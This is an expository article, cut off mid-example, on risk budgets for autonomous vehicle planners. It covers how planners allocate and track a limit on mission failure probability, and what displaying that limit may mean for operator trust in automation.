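# Risk budgets for autonomous vehicles and their effect on operator trust

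## What a risk budget is and what operator trust means

A risk budget is an upper limit on the probability that an autonomous vehicle fails at some point during a mission. A person sets the limit, and the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's route and actions, may use all of it but not exceed it. Engineers have worked on such planners for underwater vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft. The person overseeing the vehicle can also use the limit when deciding whether to step in, which connects risk budgets to older psychological research on operators' trust in automation.

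Suppose a supervisor sends an underwater vehicle to survey a canyon on the sea floor and allows a 5% chance of losing it over the whole mission, from launch to recovery. Over many missions run at that limit, she should expect to lose about one vehicle in twenty. MIT CSAIL's news article *Engineers program marine robots to take calculated risks* gives the example of underwater vehicles restricted to paths with at most a 5% chance of collision. That limit applies to each path, so a vehicle that followed ten such paths, each at the limit, would have about a 40% chance of hitting something if the risks were independent.

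### One number, two jobs

The supervisor's number is first an instruction. She specifies what she wants surveyed and how much danger she will accept, and delegates the rest, including the route. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) describe a passenger in a small self-flying aircraft who wants to leave Provincetown, spend some time over a scenic region and land in Bedford. The passenger requires that the chance of failing to reach those goals on schedule stay under 1%, and the chance of straying into a storm or a no-fly zone under 0.0001%. Ono and colleagues call such a limit a risk bound, and the corresponding formal requirement a chance constraint. Separate limits make sense because arriving late and flying into a storm are very different failures.

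Changing the limit changes what the vehicle does. MIT CSAIL describes a simulated mission east of Boston Harbor in which researchers had an underwater vehicle look for warm water and ran its planner at three levels of acceptable risk. At the lowest level, the vehicle stayed in a safe area where there was little to find. At higher levels, the planner sent it through a narrow chasm to the warm region. *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions* (Ayton, Williams and Camilli, 2019) describes the planner behind this work. Scientists decide beforehand how much risk a given reward is worth, rather than setting a single fixed limit, and the vehicle takes dangerous actions only when the likely findings justify them.

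The same number can also be used to keep the supervisor informed. If the canyon crossing uses three of her five percentage points, a display can show her that roughly two remain, and she can then shorten the survey, raise the limit or leave things as they are. *Risk-Aware Human-Cooperative Planning*, a research outline from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, combines both uses in one design. Operators give the robot high-level goals and bounds on risk, and the robot reports its risk assessments as it goes and accepts new bounds if they change their minds. The outline contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which people predict and cope with all the risk while robots carry out a plan without any representation of risk. It sets out a research aim and gives no results.

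Delegation and communication can occur separately. A planner can stay within a limit that the supervisor never sees, and her screen can show a limit that doesn't affect the route.

### How a budget differs from other ways of handling risk

Vehicles already have warnings, but these are much cruder than a risk budget. A warning goes off when a reading crosses a threshold, and until then the supervisor learns from it only that the threshold has not been reached. A live risk estimate is more informative because it gives the probability of failure now, or over the next few minutes, and changes with the surroundings. But it has no limit attached, so the supervisor still has to decide how much risk is too much.

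A budget covers the whole mission, and the planner can divide it among the mission's parts. It also runs down as the mission proceeds, which makes it easy to misread. Near the end of the survey, the vehicle may have half a percentage point left while it glides through open water with almost nothing to hit. The live risk estimate and the remaining budget would then both be close to zero. The low estimate would mean that the vehicle is in little danger at that moment, but the low budget would mean only that the planner has little room for further risk and may have to skip the last and most interesting part of the canyon.

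The traditional alternative to a risk budget is a fixed safety margin, such as a rule to stay ten metres from any rock. Ono and colleagues explain that planners need something like this because the shortest or most efficient route tends to run along the edge of an obstacle, where a small disturbance can cause a collision. A margin reduces that risk but lengthens the path, and it usually cannot eliminate the risk, since there is nearly always some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the vehicle across it. Ten metres also does not correspond to any particular probability of collision. It may be far more than a vehicle needs when its position is known accurately, and too little in a strong current with a poor position fix. Under a risk budget, the supervisor sets the acceptable probability and the planner calculates the distances needed to meet it.

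Ono and colleagues also distinguish their limit from a common method in which the planner assigns a very large penalty to failure and weighs it against the benefits of the mission. This method discourages risk, but it does not guarantee a limit on the probability of failure, because a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty.

### Trust and reliance

All these cases involve supervisory control, in which a person oversees one or more autonomous vehicles and can intervene but does not steer them continuously. What she does depends partly on her trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, such as whether the supervisor leaves the vehicle in charge, accepts its plan or takes over.

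Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators can also rely on automation they don't trust. Someone supervising six vehicles may not intervene with one she doubts because she has to attend to the other five.

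Kohn, de Visser and colleagues sort measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological types in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021). Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude with questionnaires. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* used a typical one, a 12-item checklist on which baggage screeners rated statements such as "The system is reliable" from 1 to 7. The study also measured two behaviours. It defined compliance as the percentage of times screeners agreed when the machine indicated a target, and reliance as the percentage of times they agreed when the machine indicated none. Vehicle studies need the broader sense of reliance, because a supervisor responds to plans and routes as well as alarms. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* lists suitable behaviours to measure, including choosing between manual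 and automatic operation, choosing a level of automation and accepting advice.

The questionnaires predict behaviour moderately well, but not in every setting. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, trust and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites studies in which the two diverged. In one of them, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot, and their trust ratings differed so much from their use of the bot that the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". The questionnaires themselves may be part of the problem. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that many of them mix items about attitudes with items about intentions, and that two people can both decide to rely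 on a machine when only one of them thinks it trustworthy. A count of takeovers is therefore rather weak evidence about trust.

### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See call an operator's trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They describe an accident in which the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A crew with less trust in the system might have checked the ship's position. Lee and See also describe the opposite failure in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit.

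Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, lay out the possible combinations:

| The automation is | The operator | Result | Trust implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | accepts its suggestion | Proper use | Calibrated |
| Accurate | overrides it or adjusts it wrongly | Disuse | Distrust |
| Inaccurate | overrides it and corrects it | Proper disuse | Calibrated |
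| Inaccurate | accepts its suggestion | Misuse | Overtrust |
| Inaccurate | overrides it but adjusts it wrongly | Error | Error |

A display that only raised trust would make operators more likely to accept in the fourth row as well as the first. The last column deserves some caution because it rests on inferring an attitude from a single act, and the measurement studies call that inference into question.

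Calibration is harder to judge when the vehicle has a risk budget, because the supervisor can be right or wrong about both whether the vehicle will come back and whether the stated 5% is correct. A vehicle that fails on one mission in five is within a 20% budget, but under a 5% budget the same record would mean that the planner's figures are badly off. The supervisor can learn this from experience only slowly. If the true risk were 10% per mission instead of 5%, ten missions without a loss would still happen about 35% of the time, compared with 60% if the stated figure were right. Ten safe returns are therefore weak evidence that the stated figure is right, though they may well feel like strong evidence to the supervisor.

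### Where a budget fits in a transparent display

Chen and colleagues model what an operator needs to see to understand an autonomous agent. They base the model on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around her and what will happen next. At the first level, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second level adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered. The third adds projected outcomes, including the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of the projection. An operator does not always need all three levels. Under time pressure, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough.

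A risk budget belongs to two of these levels. The limit is a constraint on the planner, so it belongs to the second, while the probability of failure that the planner computes for its chosen route is a projection and belongs to the third. The closest thing to a budget display in the report is Kilgore and Voshell's design for showing fuel. An array of blocks represents the vehicle's total fuel, coloured groups of blocks show what each plan would use, and a red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would take the fuel below the line, the blocks below it turn red. Risk could be displayed the same way, but it matters for trust that operators cannot verify the remaining risk budget by inspecting the vehicle, as they can check a fuel gauge against the tank.

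Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust, since trust in a machine should fall if a display shows that it is unreliable. They also note that extra information adds to the operator's workload because it takes effort to read. They draw on earlier research to build a framework for designers and predict better use of automation, but they do not test that prediction.

### Perceived risk, self-confidence and joint performance

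Perceived risk is how dangerous the supervisor judges the situation to be, and researchers usually measure it by asking her to rate it. It can differ a good deal from the computed probability. Chen and colleagues draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under uncertainty, which holds that people misread extreme probabilities and choose differently when the same odds describe a loss instead of a gain. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. For the underwater vehicle, this means going from a 5% risk budget to a 1% budget, which cuts expected losses to a fifth.

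Chen and colleagues' advice to designers does not fit well with the usual form of a risk budget. They suggest using ranges or graphics instead of bare numerical probabilities, presenting the chance of mission success rather than failure to military users, and providing special training where the values are extreme. "A 5% chance of loss" is a bare number, framed as a failure and near the end of the scale. They acknowledge that the evidence for their advice is mixed. In an air traffic control task, graphical information about uncertainty helped more than a single probability figure did. In another study, people who assessed probabilities made poorer bets on basketball games than people who worked from verbal cues. The supervisor of a vehicle with a risk budget may read her number differently from the people in these studies, because she has chosen an acceptable level of risk beforehand and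 they had not.

Perceived risk and trust affect each other, but both can be high at once. A supervisor can think the canyon is very dangerous and still trust the vehicle more than any alternative. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), a study of automated driving, treats perceived risk and trust as separate quantities linked by emotions.

An operator's self-confidence is her belief in her own ability to do the task. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) models it together with trust because the decision to rely on a machine depends on both. The model is based on the self-reports and behaviour of 340 people in a game-based task. An operator who doubts her own skill may hand over control to an unreliable machine. If a budget display made her doubt her own judgement without changing her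 trust in the vehicle, she would probably intervene less, and an observer who only counted takeovers would wrongly conclude that she trusted the vehicle more.

Joint performance is what the person and the machine achieve together, compared where possible with what each achieves alone. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, recorded the accuracy and speed of operators' decisions and how often they checked the automation. For a survey vehicle, the measure has to include both vehicles lost and information gathered, since a supervisor who calls the vehicle back whenever there is doubt will lose few vehicles but learn little about the canyon. Some reviews, such as *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, list joint performance as a behavioural measure of trust. This classification suits risk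 budgets poorly because one open question is whether trust improves performance.

We need separate evidence on whether a risk budget changes how dangerous the supervisor thinks the mission is, her trust in the vehicle, and her confidence in herself, and on whether she and the vehicle do better together with the budget than without it. None of these effects implies the others. For example, if the planner's probabilities were wrong, a budget might calm a nervous supervisor and raise her trust but make the results worse.

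To learn how seeing a risk budget affects supervisors' trust, an experimenter has to use the same budget in both groups' route planning but show it to only one group. If only one group's vehicle has a budget, the routes will differ as well as the screens, and supervisors may prefer the vehicle that drives more sensibly.

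## How a planner divides and spends a risk budget

A planner with a risk budget looks for the cheapest plan that stays within the supervisor's limit. Cost may mean travel time or fuel. For a vehicle mapping the sea floor it may mean height above the bottom, because a lower vehicle takes sharper measurements. With Δ for the limit, the planner has to:

minimise the expected cost of the plan, subject to P(any failure) ≤ Δ

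The condition on the right is the chance constraint. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) counts a mission as failed if the vehicle leaves the safe region at any time step.

This probability is hard to compute because failures at different moments are related. A vehicle that has drifted towards the canyon wall is probably still close to it five seconds later, so the planner can't treat each moment as independent. Computing the probability exactly requires integrating over all the vehicle's possible positions at all times together. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) notes that this integral gets harder as dimensions are added and that an exact, tractable form may not exist. Most planners therefore solve a simpler and stricter problem.

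### Boole's inequality

For two possible failures, A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B). Repeating the step for n parts of a mission shows that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This result, Boole's inequality, holds even if the failures are not independent. The planner can therefore keep the mission within the supervisor's limit, Δ, by giving each part its own limit, δ₁ to δₙ, making sure these add up to no more than Δ, and keeping each part within its limit. The choice of δ₁ to δₙ is called the risk allocation.

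Each small limit then becomes a distance. Suppose the vehicle's sideways position error follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and the nearest rock lies on one side of the planned path. To keep the chance of hitting it below δ, the path must stay at least this far away:

margin = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Ono and Williams derive the same margin for a vehicle with linear dynamics. Once the planner has its margins, it moves each wall inwards by its margin. The problem is then deterministic, so an ordinary route planner can find the best path through the remaining space.

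### Three legs of a canyon survey

In this example, the supervisor's canyon survey has a 5% risk budget and three legs: open water on the way out, a narrow channel, and open water on the way back. σ is 10 m throughout, and each leg has one point where the vehicle passes closest to rock. The planner could split the budget equally among the legs or give nearly all of it to the channel.

| Leg | Equal split: risk | Equal split: margin | Uneven split: risk | Uneven split: margin |
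|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water, outbound | 0.0167 | 21 m | 0.001 | 31 m |
| Narrow channel | 0.0167 | 21 m | 0.048 | 17 m |
| Open water, return | 0.0167 | 21 m | 0.001 | 31 m |
| Whole mission | 0.05 | | 0.05 | |

If the best line through the channel passes 18 m from the rock, the equal split rules it out and the uneven split permits it, although both meet the same 5% limit. The uneven split requires ten extra metres of clearance on the open legs, which is easy to provide where there is plenty of room. Because the tails of a Gaussian are thin, those ten metres cut the risk on an open leg by a factor of about 17.

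Ono and Williams explain the idea with the example of a racing driver who may accept only a 0.1% chance of hitting the wall during a race. Driving close to the wall saves time at corners but almost none on straights, so a good driver goes close to the wall only at corners.

### Surviving a leg refunds nothing

When the vehicle comes safely through the first leg, the supervisor may feel that it has its 5% back, since nothing has gone wrong. It doesn't. Under the equal split, the first leg used 0.0167 of the budget. Write q for the probability of failure that the vehicle may still run on the other two legs, given that it has survived the first. Seen from launch, the total has to satisfy

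0.0167 + (1 − 0.0167) × q = 0.05

so q = (0.05 − 0.0167) / (1 − 0.0167), or about 0.034. That is slightly more than the 0.0333 left by plain subtraction, because the vehicle reaches the later legs in only 98.3% of missions. If the planner restored the full 5% after the first leg, the probability of failure as seen from launch would rise to about 6.6%. *Vulcan* (2018), which describes a planning algorithm that samples possible futures, uses the same correction: it divides the risk of continuing from a safe history by one minus the risk already taken.

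A planner can reassign risk that a leg did not use. If the route on the first leg turned out to pass 31 m from the nearest rock, the vehicle ran a risk of only 0.001 there, and the planner can add the remaining 0.0157 to the channel's budget. This transfer is possible because the vehicle took less risk than planned, and the planner could have made it before the leg began. *PRO-SPECT* (2026) applies this kind of accounting to a drone that works with a ground vehicle. The planner recomputes the next few trips during the mission and adjusts their budget using the success probabilities of later trips, so that the limit on the whole mission still holds.

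### Iterative risk allocation

The uneven split above was a choice made by hand. Ono and Williams's algorithm, iterative risk allocation, finds one automatically:

1. Give every time step an equal share of the budget.
2. Convert the shares into margins and plan the best path.
3. Find the steps where the path does not touch its margin. These have more risk than they need, so move each one's share part of the way down towards the risk it actually runs. The new share is α × (old share) + (1 − α) × (actual risk), where α is a number between 0 and 1.
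4. Divide the risk this frees equally among the steps where the path does touch its margin.
5. Plan again, and stop when the path no longer improves by more than a small amount.

In the canyon example, suppose the preferred route through open water passes 31 m from rock on both open legs, which makes the actual risk there 0.001. With α = 0.3, the value Ono and Williams used in their main test, three rounds are nearly enough:

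| Round | Share of each open leg | Share of the channel | Margin in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 21.3 m |
| 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0386 | 17.7 m |
| 2 | 0.0024 | 0.0452 | 16.9 m |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0472 | 16.7 m |

No round can make the path worse. A leg that gives up risk keeps at least as much as it is using, so the old path is still allowed, and a leg that gains risk only has its walls moved back. Ono and Williams prove this, but they also note that the algorithm may settle on an allocation that is not the best possible.

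Ono and Williams tested their method in simulation on an underwater vehicle from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, using real depth data from the bay. The vehicle moved forward at 3 knots and had to stay as close to the sea floor as it could for 100 seconds, divided into 20 steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom. Random disturbances with a standard deviation of 10 m pushed it up or down. They compared their method with two older ones. Ellipsoidal relaxation replaces the mission limit with a very cautious one and spreads risk uniformly over the steps. Particle control plans against a small set of simulated futures, 20 in this test. They then simulated each plan 100,000 times to see how often it failed.

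| Method | Simulated probability of failure | Average height above the sea floor (lower is better) | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | below 0.00001 | 99.3 | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.037 | 55.2 | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 0.085 | 51.1 | 481.2 s |

Ellipsoidal relaxation left almost the whole budget unused and kept the vehicle nearly twice as high as necessary. Particle control exceeded the limit because 20 futures are too few to estimate a 5% probability accurately, and planning the dive took almost five times as long as the dive would last. Iterative risk allocation stayed within the limit and, by Ono and Williams's estimate, came within 10% of the best achievable height. It spent most of its risk near the top of an underwater mountain but still left about a quarter of the budget unused.

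A later paper, *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025), extends the method to a group of robots that share one budget set by the user. In a search and rescue mission, one robot may have to enter a dangerous area while the others stay in safe ones, and equal limits for each robot could make the mission impossible. When a robot can't find a path within its share, the planner gives it unused risk from other robots. A second version sets a penalty for risk, much as a market sets a price, and each robot weighs a shorter path against that penalty. Parimi and Williams report higher success rates than the methods they compared it with, and they also ran the system on small Crazyflie drones. However, their planner learns its risk figures from experience and adds them up along each path, so a budget in those units is not necessarily a probability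 of losing a robot.

Marques Barbosa and Löfberg address a different weakness: the margin depends on σ as well as δ. A vehicle that corrects its course firmly has a smaller position error. In the canyon, reducing σ from 10 m to 7 m would cut the channel's margin under the equal split from 21 m to 15 m, a bigger gain than reallocation achieved. But the margin is the product of a term that depends on the steering and a term that depends on the allocation, which makes the two hard to optimise together. Earlier methods alternated between them with no guarantee of converging. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare a set of steering rules in advance and have the planner choose one at the same time as the risk allocation. They demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target area.

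Many planners still divide the risk budget into equal shares because these are easier to compute. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) fixes the shares in advance and mentions optimising them as an alternative. When a supervisor sees a vehicle refuse a narrow channel, the cause may therefore be a crude allocation, and a better one might get the vehicle through without raising her limit. If no allocation works, the planner has to give up part of the mission or, in some systems, negotiate a new limit with her.

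### Keeping the account while the vehicle moves

Most vehicles replan as they go, using an approach called receding-horizon control. The planner works out a route for the next stretch, carries out the first step, takes new measurements and plans again. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a vehicle replanning this way can exceed a risk limit even when every plan stays within it.

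In their example, a car approaches two sharp curves with a 10% limit on the chance of crashing. The chance of crashing is 10% on the first curve at 100 mph and 10% on the second at 90 mph. Both curves are safe at 70 mph. The planner first plans to spend the whole limit on the first curve and take the second at 70 mph. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner makes the refund error from the canyon survey by resetting the limit to 10%, and it takes the second curve at 90 mph. The total probability of a crash is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly double the limit.

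Huang and colleagues' remedy is a budget that carries over from one plan to the next. They state the limit as an interval risk bound, which applies to any stretch of time from the start up to step T:

P(collision by step T) ≤ ρ₀ + rT

The fixed part, ρ₀, suits a single task such as the canyon survey, where r would be zero. The rate r suits a vehicle that works indefinitely, such as a truck with a limit on collisions per million steps. The budget starts at ρ₀, and at every step the planner does the following:

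1. It looks for the cheapest plan whose risk fits within the remaining budget. The risk of each future step includes the chance of a collision at that step and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop begun there.
2. It carries out the first action of that plan and subtracts the action's risk from the budget, again including the emergency stop.
3. If no plan fits, it brakes to a halt and waits until one does.
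4. It adds r to the budget.

The guarantee depends on the contingency plan, which is an emergency stop. The planner has already set aside the risk of a stop, so it can always stop without exceeding the budget. That risk is counted even if the vehicle never brakes, so the total tends to overstate the risk the vehicle has run. Huang and colleagues also count a stationary truck as safe whatever happens to it, which is reasonable in a trailer yard. An underwater vehicle in a strong current can't simply stop, so its planner would need another contingency plan, such as climbing into open water.

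In the first simulation, a large vehicle had to pass a T-junction while another turned left across its path. The limit was a 1% chance of collision, and each planner made 1,000 runs.

| Planner | Collision rate | Cost of the journey |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once, never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans, with the limit renewed each time | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans, with optimistic predictions | 1.5% | 23.87 |
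| Running risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The planner with the running budget used its whole risk allowance and had a lower journey cost than the two planners with lower collision rates. Renewing the limit did no harm here because the scene contained only one risky event. Huang and colleagues conclude that only the optimistic planner violated the limit, but the evidence is weak. Over 1,000 runs, the standard error of its collision rate is about 0.4 percentage points, so its rate of 1.5% is not clearly different from the 1% limit.

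A second simulation had three trucks and a risk limit of one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate to roughly one collision per year of operation. The running budget cut the cost of the journey by 9.6% compared with the planner that renewed its limit. No planner had a collision in 1,000 runs, but that is far too few runs to show whether any of them met the limit. Showing by trial alone that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million collision-free runs.

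Finally, they ran the planner on a real class 8 truck, the heaviest US road category, as it turned into an aisle in a trailer yard. For safety, the oncoming truck and other obstacles were simulated. The planner replanned 20 times a second, and when the virtual truck turned, the real one used most of its budget at the turning point. The demonstration shows that the calculation is fast enough for a real vehicle and that the planner uses its budget where one would expect, but a handful of runs is too few to test the probabilities.

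### A budget that refills

Engineers also use the term "risk budget" for a different quantity. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) limits the number of poor control steps within a short sliding window. In the main tests, the limit is one in any five steps. At each step, the controller measures the margin by which its chosen action keeps the car from closing in on a pedestrian too fast, and counts the step as poor if that margin falls below a threshold. The car normally uses a quick controller that ignores uncertainty about where the pedestrian is. One version of the framework switches to a slower controller, which guards against the worst 5% of sampled outcomes, as soon as the count reaches the limit. The other switches only if the quick controller also fails to find a solution.

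The hardest simulated case had three pedestrians whose positions the car could estimate only to within 5 m. Over 300 runs, the quick controller alone kept a safe distance in 67% and the cautious one alone in 98%. The two versions that switched between controllers did so in 94% and 96%. They used less than half the cautious controller's computing time and stayed closer to the intended path. When Chang and colleagues varied the threshold, the cautious controller was active in only about 1% to 3% of steps.

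Chang and colleagues' framework therefore makes the car cautious only when it needs to be. It also accounts for computations that don't finish in time, which mission-level budgets usually leave out. But the allowance for bad steps refills quickly. At 20 control steps a second, a bad step drops out of a five-step window after a quarter of a second, so the supervisor can't add up the counts to get a probability for the mission. Chang and colleagues prove that the car is safe at the end of each window if it starts safe, always has a feasible action and stays within the allowed number of bad steps. The 4% to 6% of runs that failed show that these conditions don't always hold. The team plans to test the framework on a real vehicle next.

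### When the error model is wrong

Every probability in the canyon example assumes σ = 10 m. If a stronger current raises σ to 12 m and the planner keeps its 21 m margins, the probability of failure rises from 4.9% to about 11%, assuming the three legs are independent. At 15 m it is about 22%. Small probabilities are very sensitive to the width of the bell curve, so a 20% error in σ can more than double the risk.

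The simulations above mostly can't detect this problem, because the researchers drew the disturbances from the same kind of model that the planner used. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft. The rate at which the vehicle entered a forbidden zone was at or below the requested budget at every level tested. This is good evidence that the planner's calculations were sound, but much weaker evidence that a real spacecraft would stay within its budget. Huang and colleagues say they assume that the prediction models have been learned and validated beforehand. In their second simulation, a limit of one in a million depended on a model of the other trucks that was trained on a small, manually collected dataset.

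Engineers have several partial remedies, one of which is to stop assuming that the errors are Gaussian. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* uses only the mean and spread of the errors and requires the limit to hold for every distribution that shares them. This approach still depends on an accurate estimate of the spread, and it requires much wider margins. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which makes the same minimal assumptions, the equal split in the canyon would need margins of about 77 m instead of 21 m.

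Another remedy is to reserve part of the budget for the chance that the model fails. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses a simplified model that is accurate only near the planned path. It sets aside some risk for the chance that the vehicle strays outside that region and allocates the rest to collisions with obstacles.

A vehicle can also learn its noise level as it travels. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, update the noise estimate from the vehicle's response and widen or narrow the margins to match. Their simulations had no boundary violations. However, their theoretical limit on risk is about 2% per control step, so the risk builds up over a mission, as it does with a limit on each path.

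All three remedies deal with kinds of error that the designers foresaw. A rescue robot at the Crandall Canyon mine in 2007 failed on all four runs because of a fault in its lowering system, a blocked borehole, sensors fouled by water and debris, and a tether that tangled and eventually broke. A budget for collisions would have covered hardly any of these problems.

### The objection to adding risks

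Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, from which the mine example comes, argue that planners should not add up risks along a path at all. They define risk as the probability that a robot fails to finish its path, whether it crashes or gets stuck. In a simplified form, with one cause of failure at each point, their formula is

risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

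where each r is the probability of failing at that point, given that the robot has got through all the earlier ones. By this formula, ten points with a 10% risk each give a total of 65%, whereas addition gives 100%. The formula also shows that the risk at a place depends on how the robot got there. Wheels that are already muddy from one patch of ground are more likely to slip on the next, so the planner can't attach a fixed risk to each place on the map and add up the ones it passes.

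The overstatement does not undermine the guarantee, because the sum in Boole's inequality is only an upper bound on the risk. The sum of Xiao and colleagues' values of r can never be less than the result of their formula. The gap is also small at the low risks typical of a budget. For three independent legs at 0.0167, the formula gives 0.0492 and addition gives 0.05.

The point about history is more serious, because the bound from Boole's inequality is reliable only if the separate probabilities are right, and a planner that ignores the mud will get them wrong. Xiao and colleagues can't fully solve this either. Their planner looks back only two steps, because the computation grows very quickly with each further step. They also assume that different causes of failure at the same point are independent, which they accept may not always be true.

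They tested their figures with a tethered drone in a narrow staircase. Their formula gave a risk of 0.714 for one path and 0.575 for another, and the drone failed on eight of ten flights along the first and six of ten along the second. They call this a close match, but ten flights per path are too few to show much. Eight failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The conventional method, which adds up risks, would have ranked the two paths the other way round, but it considered only visibility and the distance to obstacles. Its mistake may have come from leaving out turns and the tether rather than from adding.

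Adding risks becomes very wasteful when a planner checks the path at many closely spaced points. A single pass by a rock may add dozens of terms to the sum, although they all describe the same near miss. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found that sums and products of this kind can both be wrong by large multiples even in simple examples. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) keeps the additive method but reallocates risk to make it less cautious. However, *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) states that splitting a joint limit tends to be quite conservative in practice, even with the best possible shares.

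Planners can also underestimate risk. Checks at separate points miss collisions between them, so such methods guarantee neither an overestimate nor an underestimate of the true risk, according to *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016). Some planners also approximate the probability at each point. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) reports that certain approximations fall below the true value and can produce unsafe plans.

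Janson and colleagues avoid the sum. Their planner finds a path, simulates many attempts to follow it, counts the collisions, and then enlarges or shrinks all the obstacles until the simulated risk matches the target. Plain sampling needs about 10,000 simulations to estimate a 1% risk to within a tenth of its value, and about 100 million for a risk of one in a million. Janson and colleagues reduce the number by simulating more of the dangerous cases and correcting the estimate for this afterwards. The estimate still depends on the error model, because the simulations use it too.

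### Reading the number on the display

Suppose the vehicle has finished the first leg of the canyon survey and the supervisor's screen shows a remaining risk budget of 3.3%. If the error model is right and the planner has tracked its risk correctly, the probability of losing the vehicle on the rest of the mission is at most about 3.4%. The true risk may be well below that. In Ono and Williams's simulation, a vehicle with a 5% limit failed 3.7% of the time. A vehicle may also return with most of its budget unused because taking more risk would not have helped the mission.

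The displayed budget falls as the vehicle takes risks, whatever their outcome. Under the equal split, it drops by 1.7 percentage points on the first leg whether the vehicle passes 20 m or 1 m from the rock. A supervisor who watches it for signs of trouble will learn little unless the planner also updates its estimate of σ. If a stronger current has raised σ to 15 m but the planner still uses 10 m, the display will still show 3.3% when the real risk on the last two legs is about 15%.

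The way a planner computes risk can also make its figures inaccurate. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) describes a flaw in RAO*, a widely cited algorithm for planning under a risk limit. RAO* starts with low estimates of the risk in situations it has not yet examined. If it has to stop early, the plan it returns can be much more dangerous than it calculated. Under Huang and colleagues' method, by contrast, the remaining budget would look too low, because the planner has deducted risk for emergency stops that never took place.

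The supervisor can't correct for any of this from the percentage alone. Showing her the planner's assumed position error next to the error the vehicle has recorded so far would help. In the canyon, she could tell from readings of 15 m beside an assumed 10 m that the 3.3% is far too low.

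## Systems and expeditions in which people set a limit on risk

When no division of the risk budget will get the vehicle through its mission, either the mission or the limit has to change. Engineers have written software that proposes such changes, and oceanographers have developed a procedure for deciding on them before an expedition. Their work shows that people can state a limit on risk and act on it. They did not test how setting or seeing a limit affects an operator's trust.

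### Negotiating when no plan fits

*Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) describes software that negotiates with scientists over the schedule of a dive. The user enters a limit on the total probability that the mission fails, which here means breaking any of its timing requirements, for instance by arriving late.

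In their example, a scientist wants an underwater robot to survey a volcanic eruption on the sea floor. It is 8:00, and the eruption should begin around 10:00, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The robot needs 45 minutes to reach the site and must arrive before the eruption starts. It then needs 30 minutes to collect samples and 45 minutes to return. The scientist wants the mission finished within three hours, with less than a 5% chance of breaking any requirement.

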